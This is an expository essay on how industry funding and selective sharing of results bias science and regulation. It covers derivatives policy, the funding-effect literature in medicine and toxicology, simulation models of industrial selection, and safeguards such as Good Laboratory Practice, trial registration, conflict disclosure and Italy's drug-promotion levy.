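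The four Republican appointees disagreed. Three of them blamed ten causes, starting with a worldwide credit bubble, and objected that countries with quite different financial rules had suffered similar failures. The fourth, Peter Wallison, mainly blamed American housing policy. He argued that the inquiry had found no good evidence that derivatives spread failure from firm to firm, and that AIG was an outlier. Swaps insuring the debt of Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, settled within five weeks for a net $5.2 billion.

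Wallison's example is strong evidence that the Lehman contracts did less damage than people had feared. But nobody knew the net figure when Lehman failed, and some estimates of the contracts outstanding were as high as $400 billion. Regular reports could have reduced that uncertainty even if derivatives did not cause the crisis.

Better data might not have saved AIG. The Office of Thrift Supervision had authority over AIG's parent company and could have examined the swaps business closely, but it failed to recognise the danger in time.

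### Belief and influence

The documents show that officials had a sincere theory of why regulation was unnecessary, though the financial industry also tried to persuade them. The Inquiry Commission counted $2.7 billion of reported federal lobbying by the sector between 1999 and 2008, and Rubin had been co-chairman of Goldman Sachs.

Greenspan (1998), in *The Commodity Exchange Act and OTC derivatives*, argued that professional traders protect themselves by checking whom they deal with, and that dealers fear losing their reputations. He gave reasons that anyone could dispute, and he weakened his own case by acknowledging that no widespread fall in asset prices had tested traders' risk management since 1994. He had "no doubt" that losses would grow in the next downturn. In October 2008 he told Congress that he was in "shocked disbelief" that lenders' self-interest had not protected their shareholders.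 Someone merely repeating the industry's arguments would have had little reason to make either admission.

Officials could be sincere and still be influenced by the industry. Those who already trusted the market found the dealers' reports of disruption easy to believe, and the dealers were their main source of information about it. Belief in market discipline explains Greenspan's opposition to new rules fairly well, but it explains less well why officials resisted collecting information, since market discipline works better when traders and regulators know who is exposed to whom. Fear of legal uncertainty accounts for some of that resistance, but Congress could have removed the uncertainty while also requiring dealers to report.

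### Economists with clients

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act reversed much of the 2000 law. It required dealers to report swaps to central databases and told the CFTC to limit the size of speculative positions in commodities. Economists disagreed about whether speculation had raised the prices of food and fuel, so their research became important in designing the limits.

In December 2013 David Kocieniewski of the *New York Times* reported that some prominent defenders of speculation had financial ties to the business. Craig Pirrong of the University of Houston had earned money from companies in the commodities trade and often did not mention it when he argued against the limits. Scott Irwin of the University of Illinois had consulted for a firm that served investors, and the owner of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had given his university more than $1 million. Both men denied that money had affected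 their conclusions.

They may well have been right about speculation. Economists without such ties had also found little sign that it caused the price rises of 2008, though Ke Tang and Wei Xiong (2012) found that the prices of commodities in popular investment indexes had begun to move more closely with the price of oil. The payments are consistent with industrial selection. Readers could have examined the work more closely if they had known of the ties, but in many cases they had no way to find out.

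The problem extended beyond commodities. Jessica Carrick-Hagenbarth and Gerald Epstein (2012) studied 19 academic economists who belonged to two groups proposing financial reforms. Most had ties to private financial firms and seldom disclosed them in their papers or newspaper articles. The sample is small, and the study cannot show whether the ties changed anyone's advice. In January 2012 the American Economic Association began requiring authors in its journals to disclose payments of $10,000 or more from interested parties over the previous three years.

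### The suspended research programme

The CFTC had excellent data of its own on exchange trading. It held confidential records of individual futures trades, and its chief economist, Andrei Kirilenko, brought in outside academics to help study them. In one working paper, Kirilenko, Matthew Baron and Jonathan Brogaard found that high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, made steady profits at the expense of slower traders.

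In late 2012, around the time newspapers reported this finding, lawyers for CME Group, which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, complained that academics had used confidential trading data in published research. The CFTC suspended the programme, and outside researchers lost access to the data.

The complaint raised a real legal issue, because the Commodity Exchange Act forbids the CFTC to publish information that would reveal a trader's positions or trade secrets. The agency's inspector general reviewed the affair in 2014 and found faults in how it had taken on outside researchers. CME Group earned fees from high-frequency trading, so it had a commercial reason to dislike some of the research, but its motives are hard to establish from the complaint alone. The CFTC could have corrected its paperwork and checked each paper for confidential details while the research continued. Instead,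 it stopped the whole programme, including studies that had revealed nothing about any individual trader.

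## Measuring and modelling the effect of industry funding

The commodity economists' clients show that conclusions can align with funding, but a few cases cannot show how often this happens. Since the 1990s researchers have tried to measure this by collecting many studies of one question, sorting them by funder, and comparing their conclusions. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) counts hundreds of such comparisons in medicine. Clinical trials suit the method because most reports disclose their funding, and trials in the same area are often similar enough to pool.

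### Sorting conclusions by funder

In a 1998 paper, Barnes and Bero compared 106 review articles on the health effects of second-hand smoke, of which 39, or 37 per cent, concluded that it was not harmful. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 reached that conclusion, compared with 10 of the other 75.

Barnes and Bero estimated an odds ratio of 88.4 after adjusting for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. Authors with ties were about seven times as likely as the rest to find no harm, not 88 times, because the proportions were 94 per cent and 13 per cent. The odds ratio is much larger because it compares odds of 29 to 2 with odds of 10 to 65, which gives about 94 before any adjustment. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 16 to 477, mainly because so few authors with ties found harm. The exact figure is therefore very uncertain, but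 even an odds ratio of 16 is a very strong association.

These authors were reviewing much the same literature, so differences between products cannot explain why their conclusions differed. But Barnes and Bero could not tell whether the industry's money had changed anyone's mind or had gone to people who already doubted the evidence.

Bisphenol A, an ingredient of polycarbonate plastic and the linings of food cans, produced an even cleaner split. Vom Saal and Hughes (2005), in *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A*, found 115 published studies of low doses in animals, 94 of which reported significant effects. The public health blog Effect Measure (2005) reprinted their breakdown by funder: 94 of 104 government-funded studies found effects, and none of the 11 industry-funded studies did. If funding had made no difference, the chance of all 11 industry studies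 landing among the 21 negative ones would be about one in two billion. ("Low" meant less than 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, which is a thousand times the official reference dose. Only 31 of the studies found effects below the reference dose itself.)

Study design, unlike chance, is a serious explanation for the split between industry-funded and government-funded results. Vom Saal and Hughes pointed out that many of the studies that found no effect used a strain of rat unsuitable for research on oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A mimics. Some industry-funded studies also disregarded their positive controls, which are animals given a substance known to have the effect, to check that the test can detect it. Tyl, who had directed some of the disputed studies, defended the other side in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation*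 (2009). She distinguished tests that follow official guidelines from exploratory research, which has a different role in assessing a hazard. If companies mostly paid for guideline tests and governments mostly for exploratory work, some of the split comes from the type of study. A fairer comparison would match the studies by animal, dose and method before sorting them by funder.

The American Plastics Council paid the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis to review the evidence on bisphenol A. The center considered 19 studies and judged the evidence very weak. The report was published two and a half years after it was written, so some of the studies it left out were too recent to include. But vom Saal and Hughes (2006), in *Bisphenol A*, also called the choice of the 19 selective.

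### The Cochrane review

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has pooled comparisons of this kind for drugs and medical devices. The 2017 version of its review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues) combines 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials. The table gives its main results. A risk ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in industry-sponsored studies.

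| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a drug, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The effect is much smaller than in the tobacco reviews, but it applies to a large share of medicine. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. The result on harms, which matters most to a safety regulator, is too imprecise to be very useful.

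The estimate has been fairly stable. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that the 2012 version of the review gave a ratio of 1.32 for positive outcomes. Cochrane's website still carried the 2017 version in August 2026, so the pooled figures are based on papers that Lundh and colleagues found by mid-2015. Newer evidence points in the same direction. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92 per cent of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 per cent of trials with both industry and other funding. All of these trials had some industry funding, so the comparison cannot show what fully independent trials would have found.

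Some comparisons find no funding effect. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* examined 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics or similar ingredients, and found no significant link between the funder and the conclusion. But 32 of the 40 industry-funded trials had positive conclusions, compared with 7 of the 11 that declared other funding. The ratio of these proportions is 1.26, close to Cochrane's average, and a comparison group of 11 trials was too small to distinguish such an effect from chance. Surgery is a better counterexample. Of 11 studies of surgical trials, five found an association with sponsorship and six did not. Those six included the only two studies that had searched for trials systematically.

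### The same drugs under different funders

Cochrane's ratios could arise because companies fund drugs that really are better, which would involve no bias, or because they test their drugs against weak alternatives. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that drug companies do both. It then removed both effects by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs under different funders.

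Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing the drug with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

For each pair of drugs, Oostrom measured how far a drug outperformed the alternative in trials involving its maker, then subtracted the gap in trials without the maker. In trials of paroxetine sponsored by its maker, 47 per cent of patients responded to the drug and 31 per cent to a placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25 and 23 per cent, a gap of 2 points. The funding effect for this pair is therefore 14 points.

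Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its maker was involved. That is about half of the average drug's advantage over the weakest treatment in its trial, which was 0.35 standard deviations. The effect was larger when both sets of trials being compared had industry funding than when one set had no sponsor. This is consistent with each company's trials favouring its own drug, because the two sets would then be biased in opposite directions when both were industry-funded.

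Dose, trial length and patient characteristics did not explain the difference. Including unpublished trials removed most of it, so the main cause was probably selective publication. The effect was also smaller among trials registered in advance. Oostrom could not rule out unreported differences in trial design, and there were too few antipsychotic trials to establish an effect for those drugs alone. Even so, this is much better evidence that sponsorship itself matters than a simple count of favourable trials.

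### What quality checks miss

Sponsored studies in the Cochrane review did about as well as others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding. Reviewers apply these checks to one study at a time, looking at whether researchers assigned patients at random, concealed the assignment and kept track of people who dropped out. A company could run ten flawless trials and publish only the three with the most favourable results, and all three would pass.

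The checks also do not cover whether a study's question was worth asking or whether its conclusions fit its results. Cochrane found less agreement between results and conclusions in sponsored studies than in others. Authors can accurately report that a drug did no better than its rival and still recommend it, and an official who reads only the summary will see the recommendation.

Reviews of research on artificial sweeteners and body weight show a similar pattern, though the numbers are very small. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* rated three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener companies as having a high risk of bias, and 20 of the 23 reviews with no known industry sponsor. The sponsored reviews looked no worse than the rest by this measure, but three of the four had results favourable to sweeteners, compared with one of the 23.

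### Questions that nobody funds

These comparisons cover only existing studies, so they miss any effect of funding on which studies researchers do. Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 papers on this effect in 2018. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and found that companies favoured work on products, processes and activities that could be sold. Seven used internal documents to examine how companies had reshaped whole fields by funding topics that supported their legal and political positions. The other ten used surveys and interviews, and found that researchers were generally aware that a sponsor could affect their choice of questions.

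The tobacco industry's research committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, an asbestos expert at the US National Cancer Institute. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) notes that Hueper's methods were sound and that asbestos does cause lung cancer. For the cigarette companies, his work was distraction research, which drew attention away from smoking. No measure of the funding effect would detect this distraction, because independent researchers asking Hueper's question would have reached the same answer.

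### How honest scientists can produce a biased field

Barnes and Bero could not tell whether industry had paid people for their conclusions or chosen people who already held them. Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that choosing whom to fund is enough to mislead a whole field. Their main case is anti-arrhythmic drugs.

In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to know whether patients lived longer, which took years to measure. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became steadier, which took days or weeks. Drug companies supported the quicker method. Morganroth's views on method were much the same before and after he received industry support. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously,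 the companies cancelled his contracts. The quick method became standard even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial, in which industry-funded researchers played leading roles, showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. Estimates of the deaths they caused start in the tens of thousands.

A critic could still suspect that the money had unconsciously influenced the researchers, so Holman and Bruner built a simulation that rules this out. Twenty simulated scientists choose between a drug, with which 45 per cent of patients recover, and no treatment, with which 50 per cent recover. Each scientist repeatedly tries whichever option seems better, shares the results with colleagues and revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The scientists measure success in slightly different ways, so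 the drug may appear to work 49 per cent of the time by one method and 42 per cent by another.

The company funds every scientist whose method puts the drug above 48 per cent, and the money pays for extra trials. Now and then a scientist leaves, and a newcomer copies another scientist's method. The newcomer is more likely to copy scientists who run more trials.

Suppose one scientist leaves and a newcomer takes their place. The 19 who remain each run 75 trials a round, and four of them use a method that makes the drug look better than it is. The newcomer has a 21 per cent chance of learning that method (4 out of 19). If the company pays for 100 extra trials by each of the four, they run 700 of the 1,825 trials, and the chance rises to 38 per cent. The funded scientists also have more data to share, which influences colleagues who never change their methods.

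In the simulations, even modest funding made the group significantly less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding made it less likely still. Funding had no such effect when everyone used the same method, because the company then could not choose researchers by their method. A wide variety of methods made the group less reliable even without a company.

Public funding can make matters worse if a government agency rewards the most productive researchers, because the extra money will go to those whom the industry has already made productive. Holman and Bruner compare this policy with one in which the agency ignores industry-funded trials when judging a researcher's record.

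The simulation cannot show how much of the bias in cardiology arose this way, but the history fits the model closely. Bak-Coleman and colleagues raise the same concern about academics who work with technology companies.

### Selective sharing

An earlier model, published by Holman and Bruner in 2015, included a scientist whose results were always biased towards the company's product and who never changed position. Weatherall and colleagues describe two defences in this model. The honest scientists did better when they all shared results with one another, and when they ignored results that seemed very unlikely given what they already believed. Large studies helped with the second defence because they made biased results easier to spot. But ignoring surprising results is risky because some of them may be true, and in other models similar rules can leave a community permanently divided.

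Weatherall and colleagues built a model in which all the scientists are honest and publish everything. A familiar option works half the time and a new one works slightly more often, but the scientists do not know at first that the new one is better. Policymakers start out doubting the new option, run no experiments and hear directly from only some of the scientists. A company sees all the results and forwards to the policymakers only those that happen to favour the worse option. In many simulations, every scientist became more than 99 per cent sure that the new option was better, while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite.

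### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Take a product that is either harmful, in which case each observation points to harm with probability 0.6, or harmless, in which case the probability is 0.4. In fact it is harmful. In a study of *n* observations, where *n* is even, the chance that fewer than half point to harm is the sum of

*n*! / (*i*! (*n* − *i*)!) × 0.6^*i* × 0.4^(*n* − *i*)

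for every *i* from 0 to *n*/2 − 1. For ten observations this comes to 0.166, so about 17 in 100 such studies have fewer than five observations pointing to harm. For a hundred observations it comes to 0.017, so only about 2 in 100 studies have fewer than fifty.

A reader who uses Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of harm by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4) for each observation that points to harm, and divides them by 1.5 for each one that does not. If four of a study's ten observations point to harm, the six that do not outnumber them by two, so the reader divides the odds by 1.5², or 2.25.

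Now suppose that scientists publish 100 studies of ten observations each, and a company sends the reader only the 17 that look reassuring. Typically, about eleven of these would have four observations pointing to harm, four would have three, and two would have two. Together, the 17 studies contain 50 more observations pointing away from harm than towards it. A reader who started with even odds would then put the odds that the product was harmless at about 640 million to one (1.5 to the power of 50). In the full set of 1,000 observations, about 600 point to harm, so a reader who saw them all would be even more certain, correctly, that the product was harmful.

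If the scientists had instead split the same 1,000 observations into ten studies of 100, the company would have had an 84 per cent chance of finding no reassuring study to send. A single unlucky study would also have done little damage. A result of 49 in 100 shifts the reader's odds exactly as much as 4 in 10, because in both cases one outcome occurs two more times than the other.

The reader could also consult some scientists directly. A study picked at random has, on average, two more observations for harm than against, so about 25 such studies would cancel the company's 17. But if twice as many scientists worked on the question, the company would have about 34 studies to send, and 25 would no longer be enough. Weatherall and colleagues also found in their simulations that when policymakers listened to a fixed number of scientists, more research often left them worse informed.

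The reader mistakenly treats the 17 studies as a fair sample. Someone who knew that there were 100 studies, and that the company had sent every reassuring one, could work out that a harmless product would have produced about 63 reassuring studies. Because 17 is far fewer than that, the same studies would then be strong evidence of harm. Knowing how many studies were carried out is therefore almost as useful as seeing their results, and a register of trials can help to establish that number.

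Unlike the reader in this example, real officials usually know when a company has sent them something. The model's policymakers never allow for the source, so the model probably overstates how badly a sceptical regulator would do. It also counts the same result twice if it arrives from both a scientist and the company. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting as a check, the company's influence weakened, but the overall pattern remained.

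### When the company does its own studies

Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a company that runs honest experiments but publishes only the favourable results. The company does best by making each study as small as possible. With 1,000 observations of the harmful product above, it could run 1,000 studies of one observation each and publish the 400 or so that showed no harm, whereas a single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly find harm. No journal would accept a study with one observation, but the company still has an incentive to make its studies as small as reviewers will tolerate. Forwarding other people's results is often a better strategy, because it costs less and readers cannot dismiss the research as industry-funded.

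Balanced reporting can slow policymakers down, even when journalists have no stake in the answer. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to cover controversial issues in a balanced way. In the model, policymakers take longer to reach the truth when a journalist always reports one result from each side. They still reach it because results on the correct side are stronger on average.

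A company's chances of misleading policymakers depend heavily on how much the two options differ. As the difference grows, misleading results become rare and policymakers learn the truth despite the company. This fits the history of tobacco, where the industry had far more conflicting studies to use on second-hand smoke than on smoking, because the relative risks from second-hand smoke are much smaller. The simulations cannot prove that selective sharing delayed smoking restrictions, and Weatherall and colleagues rely on historians' work for that claim.

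One proposal is for funders to pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, or for scientists to combine small studies before publishing. Either would leave a company with fewer chance findings to pick from, but would not correct a bad method. A strain of rat that hardly responds to oestrogen will give misleading results about bisphenol A however many rats the researchers use. With only a few large studies, a sponsor would also have fewer study designs to influence.

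## Safeguards tried from 1976 to 2021

The first safeguard of this period addressed a lack of data. Governments had not yet tackled the subtler problem of regulators not knowing how many studies a company had run. A regulator who knows this is much harder to mislead.

### Good Laboratory Practice

In the early 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), in Illinois, was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. It carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, more than a third of those done in private American laboratories. In 1976 the FDA found inconsistent data in one of these studies and began to examine others. Philip Smith, a former assistant toxicologist at IBT, later testified that wild rats got into the animal rooms and chewed the feet of caged rats, and that he had watched a superior, Paul Wright, invent body weights "out of his head" for periods with no records.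 Wright had come from the chemical company Monsanto, IBT's largest customer, and returned to it in 1972. In 1983 a federal court convicted Wright and two former IBT colleagues of fraud.

The FDA proposed rules for Good Laboratory Practice in 1976 and finalized them in 1978, as Peterson records in *FDA GLP Regulations*. The rules require a laboratory to write a plan before a study begins, put one scientist in charge, and keep the raw data and tissue samples. A quality assurance unit, whose staff do not work on the study, checks the work while it is under way. Inspectors can then trace a figure in the final report back to the original record. The watchdog group POGO quotes the FDA's summary of the objections in its *Follow-up letter to CDRH Director Daniel Schultz*. Some critics said the agency had no authority to demand such records, and others said small laboratories could not afford to follow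 the rules.

An inspector would have found that Wright's numbers did not come from any weighings. It is hard to say how much fraud the rules have prevented, because nobody measured how common fraud was before 1976.

Monsanto also influenced IBT's work in ways that the rules do not address, since a laboratory with perfect records could still repeat studies or change its wording to suit a client. When early results on PCBs, chemicals Monsanto sold for electrical equipment and paint, were less favourable than it had hoped, the company arranged to repeat some of the studies "to arrive at better conclusions". In 1975 a Monsanto manager asked IBT to replace the phrase "slightly tumorigenic" in a draft report with "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and IBT agreed.

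The rules also do not cover the choice of what to test. If a chemical harms memory and its maker pays for a test that counts liver tumours, an inspector can confirm that the counts are correct, but the test will not reveal the harm to memory.

Companies have since argued against other people's research on the grounds that it did not comply with the rules. University laboratories seldom follow them, partly because of the cost and partly because they are often developing new tests. In the dispute over bisphenol A, the FDA's draft assessment of 2008 relied mainly on industry-funded studies that complied, and the agency's own science advisers criticised it for setting aside so many others. Standard tests do help regulators, who can audit them and compare one chemical with another. But compliance shows that a laboratory kept proper records, not that its test could detect the harm.

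### The Health Effects Institute

In the late 1970s American carmakers and the EPA distrusted each other's research on exhaust. Amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1977 barred emission controls that created an unreasonable risk to health, so the carmakers needed evidence that their regulator would believe. In 1980 the two sides set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to produce it. Its *HEI Sponsors* describes "balanced funding" from the EPA and the worldwide motor industry.

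HEI separates the people who commission research from those who judge it. A research committee of outside scientists chooses the questions and selects researchers by competition. A review committee, which has no part in choosing the studies, assesses the results and publishes a commentary with them. HEI publishes the findings whichever side they help. The sponsors have no right of approval like the one Ethyl obtained over the Bureau of Mines study in 1924.

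HEI's best-known work is an independent reanalysis of Harvard's Six Cities study. In 1993 the Harvard researchers reported on 8,111 adults they had followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. After they adjusted for smoking and other factors, the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA used the study to support new limits on fine particles in 1997, and industry groups demanded the raw data. The researchers had promised the participants confidentiality, so Harvard asked HEI to organise the reanalysis instead of releasing the data.

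A team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa received the data, checked samples of them against the original records and repeated the analysis, estimating the increase at 28 per cent. The team then tried many other statistical models and added variables that the Harvard group had not used. The association remained, though it was stronger among people with less education. This was good evidence that the Harvard group had not made a serious mistake or picked a convenient model. The reanalysis could not prove that particles caused the deaths, because reanalysing observational data leaves most of the original study's weaknesses in place.

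HEI's sponsors remain free to pay for research elsewhere. In 2007 BMW, an HEI sponsor, joined Volkswagen, Daimler and the parts maker Bosch in founding a separate research group in Germany. In 2014 that group paid for an experiment intended to show that modern cars were clean, in which ten monkeys breathed diesel exhaust. The car Volkswagen supplied for the experiment had software that cut its emissions during tests.

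The Health Effects Institute (HEI) was still operating in November 2026, when it was taking applications for a three-year research award and for summer fellowships. A federal grant record on the site HigherGov describes an EPA contribution to the institute's plan for 2025 to 2030. Balanced funding is vulnerable to either sponsor withdrawing. The other would then pay for most of the work, and the side that had left would have little reason to trust the findings.

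### Trial registration

Neither safeguard helps a regulator find a study that a company finished but never disclosed. A 1997 American law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials for serious diseases, which opened in 2000. Many companies ignored it at first. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of concealing trials of the antidepressant paroxetine in children. That September the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish new trials only if researchers had registered them before enrolling patients.

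A trial's entry gives its design and its primary outcome, the measure by which the researchers will judge the treatment. Outsiders can use the entries to count trials that are never published in a journal. Naming the primary outcome in advance also makes it harder for researchers to measure ten things and report only the one that improved. If a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of looking beneficial on each measure, it has a 22 per cent chance of looking beneficial on at least one of ten independent measures (1 − 0.975¹⁰).

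Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication. Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other heart-related measure. Without a declared primary outcome, researchers might have claimed success in nearly half of the later trials, not far below the earlier rate.

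Other things also changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. They tested whether more trials were comparing new drugs with existing drugs, which makes a benefit harder to show than comparing them with placebos, but the share using a placebo hardly changed (60 per cent before, 64 per cent after). A loss of industry money cannot explain the fall either, because 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support. Two explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute was also directly involved in running nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

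The choice of outcome explains little of the fall in the success rate. Many of the earlier trials in Kaplan and Irvin's list measured something like blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, which may be easier to improve than survival. But among trials whose primary outcome was death or an event such as a stroke, about 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards. The trials' dates make it harder to credit registration with the fall. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, when there was no public register. Their researchers must have registered partway through or near the end, which could still have stopped them from switching outcomes but cannot have influenced the original designs.

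Low success rates are also common in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that only 33 of 120 had a primary outcome that significantly favoured the treatment. Registration probably contributed to the drop in the success rate of heart trials from 57 to 8 per cent, but it should not get credit for the whole drop. Those heart trials also had a government funder, so the figures may understate or overstate registration's effect on companies' own research.

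Trial registration does little unless someone compares the registry entry with the published paper. Ben Goldacre and colleagues did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals. Only nine had reported their outcomes properly. Reports of the other 58 together omitted hundreds of declared outcomes and added hundreds of new ones without disclosing the changes.

### Disclosure of conflicts

Emery Hayhurst was advising Ethyl when he endorsed leaded petrol in an unsigned editorial, and readers had no way to know about the tie. Medical journals began asking authors to declare such ties in the 1980s, and disclosure has since become the most common remedy for conflicts of interest. It relies on readers knowing how far to discount what they read, and on authors writing the same thing whether or not they disclose.

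Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested both assumptions with jars of coins and 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some students were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away and earned more for an accurate guess. The others were advisers, who could examine the jar closely and then sent an estimator a suggested value. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. In the other two groups, they earned more when it was too high, and in one of these the estimators saw a note in large type disclosing this. The table gives average amounts from Cain's doctoral dissertation. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

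| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by another $4. The estimators trusted the advice less, but the average gap between the suggestions and their guesses widened by only about $2.50. They earned less than estimators who did not know about the conflict, while the advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers exaggerated because they expected the estimators to discount their advice, and that others felt a warning had made exaggeration fair.

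The experiment has a flaw, which Cain acknowledges. The students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice often pushed them towards the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but the errors grew because individual guesses varied more. A second experiment used house prices and gave the estimators better information. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah report in *The Limits of Transparency* (2011) that estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

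Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, advisers gained if people chose the worse of two lotteries. Of the people advised to choose the worse one, 52 per cent did so when the adviser kept quiet about the conflict, and 81 per cent when the adviser disclosed it. People told of the conflict trusted the advice less but did not want to seem to accuse the adviser of corruption. The pressure to follow the advice weakened when the disclosure came from someone else, or when people could decide in private.

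Experiments on disclosure have had mixed results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people discounted biased advice better when they also received unbiased advice and knew which was which. Regulators are closer to that position than a student in an experiment who has ten seconds to look at a jar, because they can compare sponsored studies with independent ones. Researchers also need to know who paid for each study to measure the funding effect.

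Declaring a financial tie is less useful when almost everyone has one. Kaplan and Irvin found that in every later heart trial whose paper included a disclosure section, at least one author had a paid consulting relationship with industry. Firms can also disclose so vaguely that readers learn nothing. Cain quotes a notice in which the brokerage Charles Schwab warns that it, its staff or its consultants "may have" positions in the companies it discusses, which is true of almost any broker.

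### Italy's levy on drug promotion

Disclosure leaves the sponsor in charge of what researchers study. A drug company has little reason to fund a trial for a disease with few patients, or a trial that might show a cheaper product is better. A 2003 Italian law requires drug companies to pay 5 per cent of their promotional spending into a public fund, and since 2005 the Italian Medicines Agency has used part of it for independent research. Liberati, Traversa and colleagues report in *Feasibility and challenges of independent research on drugs* that the first three calls for proposals led to 151 approved studies, at a cost of about €78 million.

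One of the studies compared two treatments for severe haemophilia A, in which the blood lacks a clotting protein called factor VIII. Doctors can replace it with factor VIII from donated plasma or with a much more expensive version made by genetic engineering, but some patients develop antibodies that disable the treatment. Researchers randomly assigned 251 previously untreated patients to one product or the other. Those given the engineered version developed antibodies at 1.87 times the rate of those given the plasma version. The makers of the engineered version had no commercial reason to pay for this comparison.

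Traversa, Masiero and colleagues (2016), in *Italian program for independent research on drugs*, followed up 62 of the programme's studies of rare diseases. Researchers had published 39 of them (63 per cent) by late 2015. That compares well with 59 per cent of 894 trials approved by ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada, even though those trials had a longer follow-up. Traversa and colleagues judged that 4 of the 39 might transform treatment and another 12 gave conclusive answers. They relied on each study's stated conclusions, and two of the evaluators had co-written the earlier account by Liberati and colleagues, so outside evaluators might have rated the studies less favourably.

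Levy money makes researchers independent of the companies but not of the government. The agency stopped its calls for rare-disease research after 2007 and had put the whole programme on hold by early 2016, which Traversa and colleagues attribute partly to scepticism about independent research. Funding later resumed. *Rare disease clinical trials in Italy (2022–May 2026)* (De Paola, Galliccia and colleagues, 2026) counts 282 studies in nine calls up to 2018, and a further call worth €17.8 million in 2025. It also reports that non-commercial trials made up a small and shrinking share of Italy's rare-disease research, so the levy has not reversed the dominance of commercial sponsors.

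Italy's levy on drug companies' promotional spending is now 7 per cent. According to the Italian Medicines Agency's *Self-certification and 7% contribution*, companies certify their own spending and leave out staff costs. The levy therefore presumably does not cover sales representatives' wages, though visits to doctors are a large part of how companies promote drugs.

### Notifying food-safety studies in Europe

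In 2017 more than a million Europeans signed a petition asking the EU to ban glyphosate and to approve pesticides on the basis of studies commissioned by public authorities instead of manufacturers. Mondaq's *What you need to know about the new regulation on transparency* traces the EU's response to this petition and to a review of food law. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) left companies in charge of their own studies but required them to announce each one in advance. The regulation has applied since 27 March 2021 and covers pesticides, food additives, genetically modified crops and other products that need approval.

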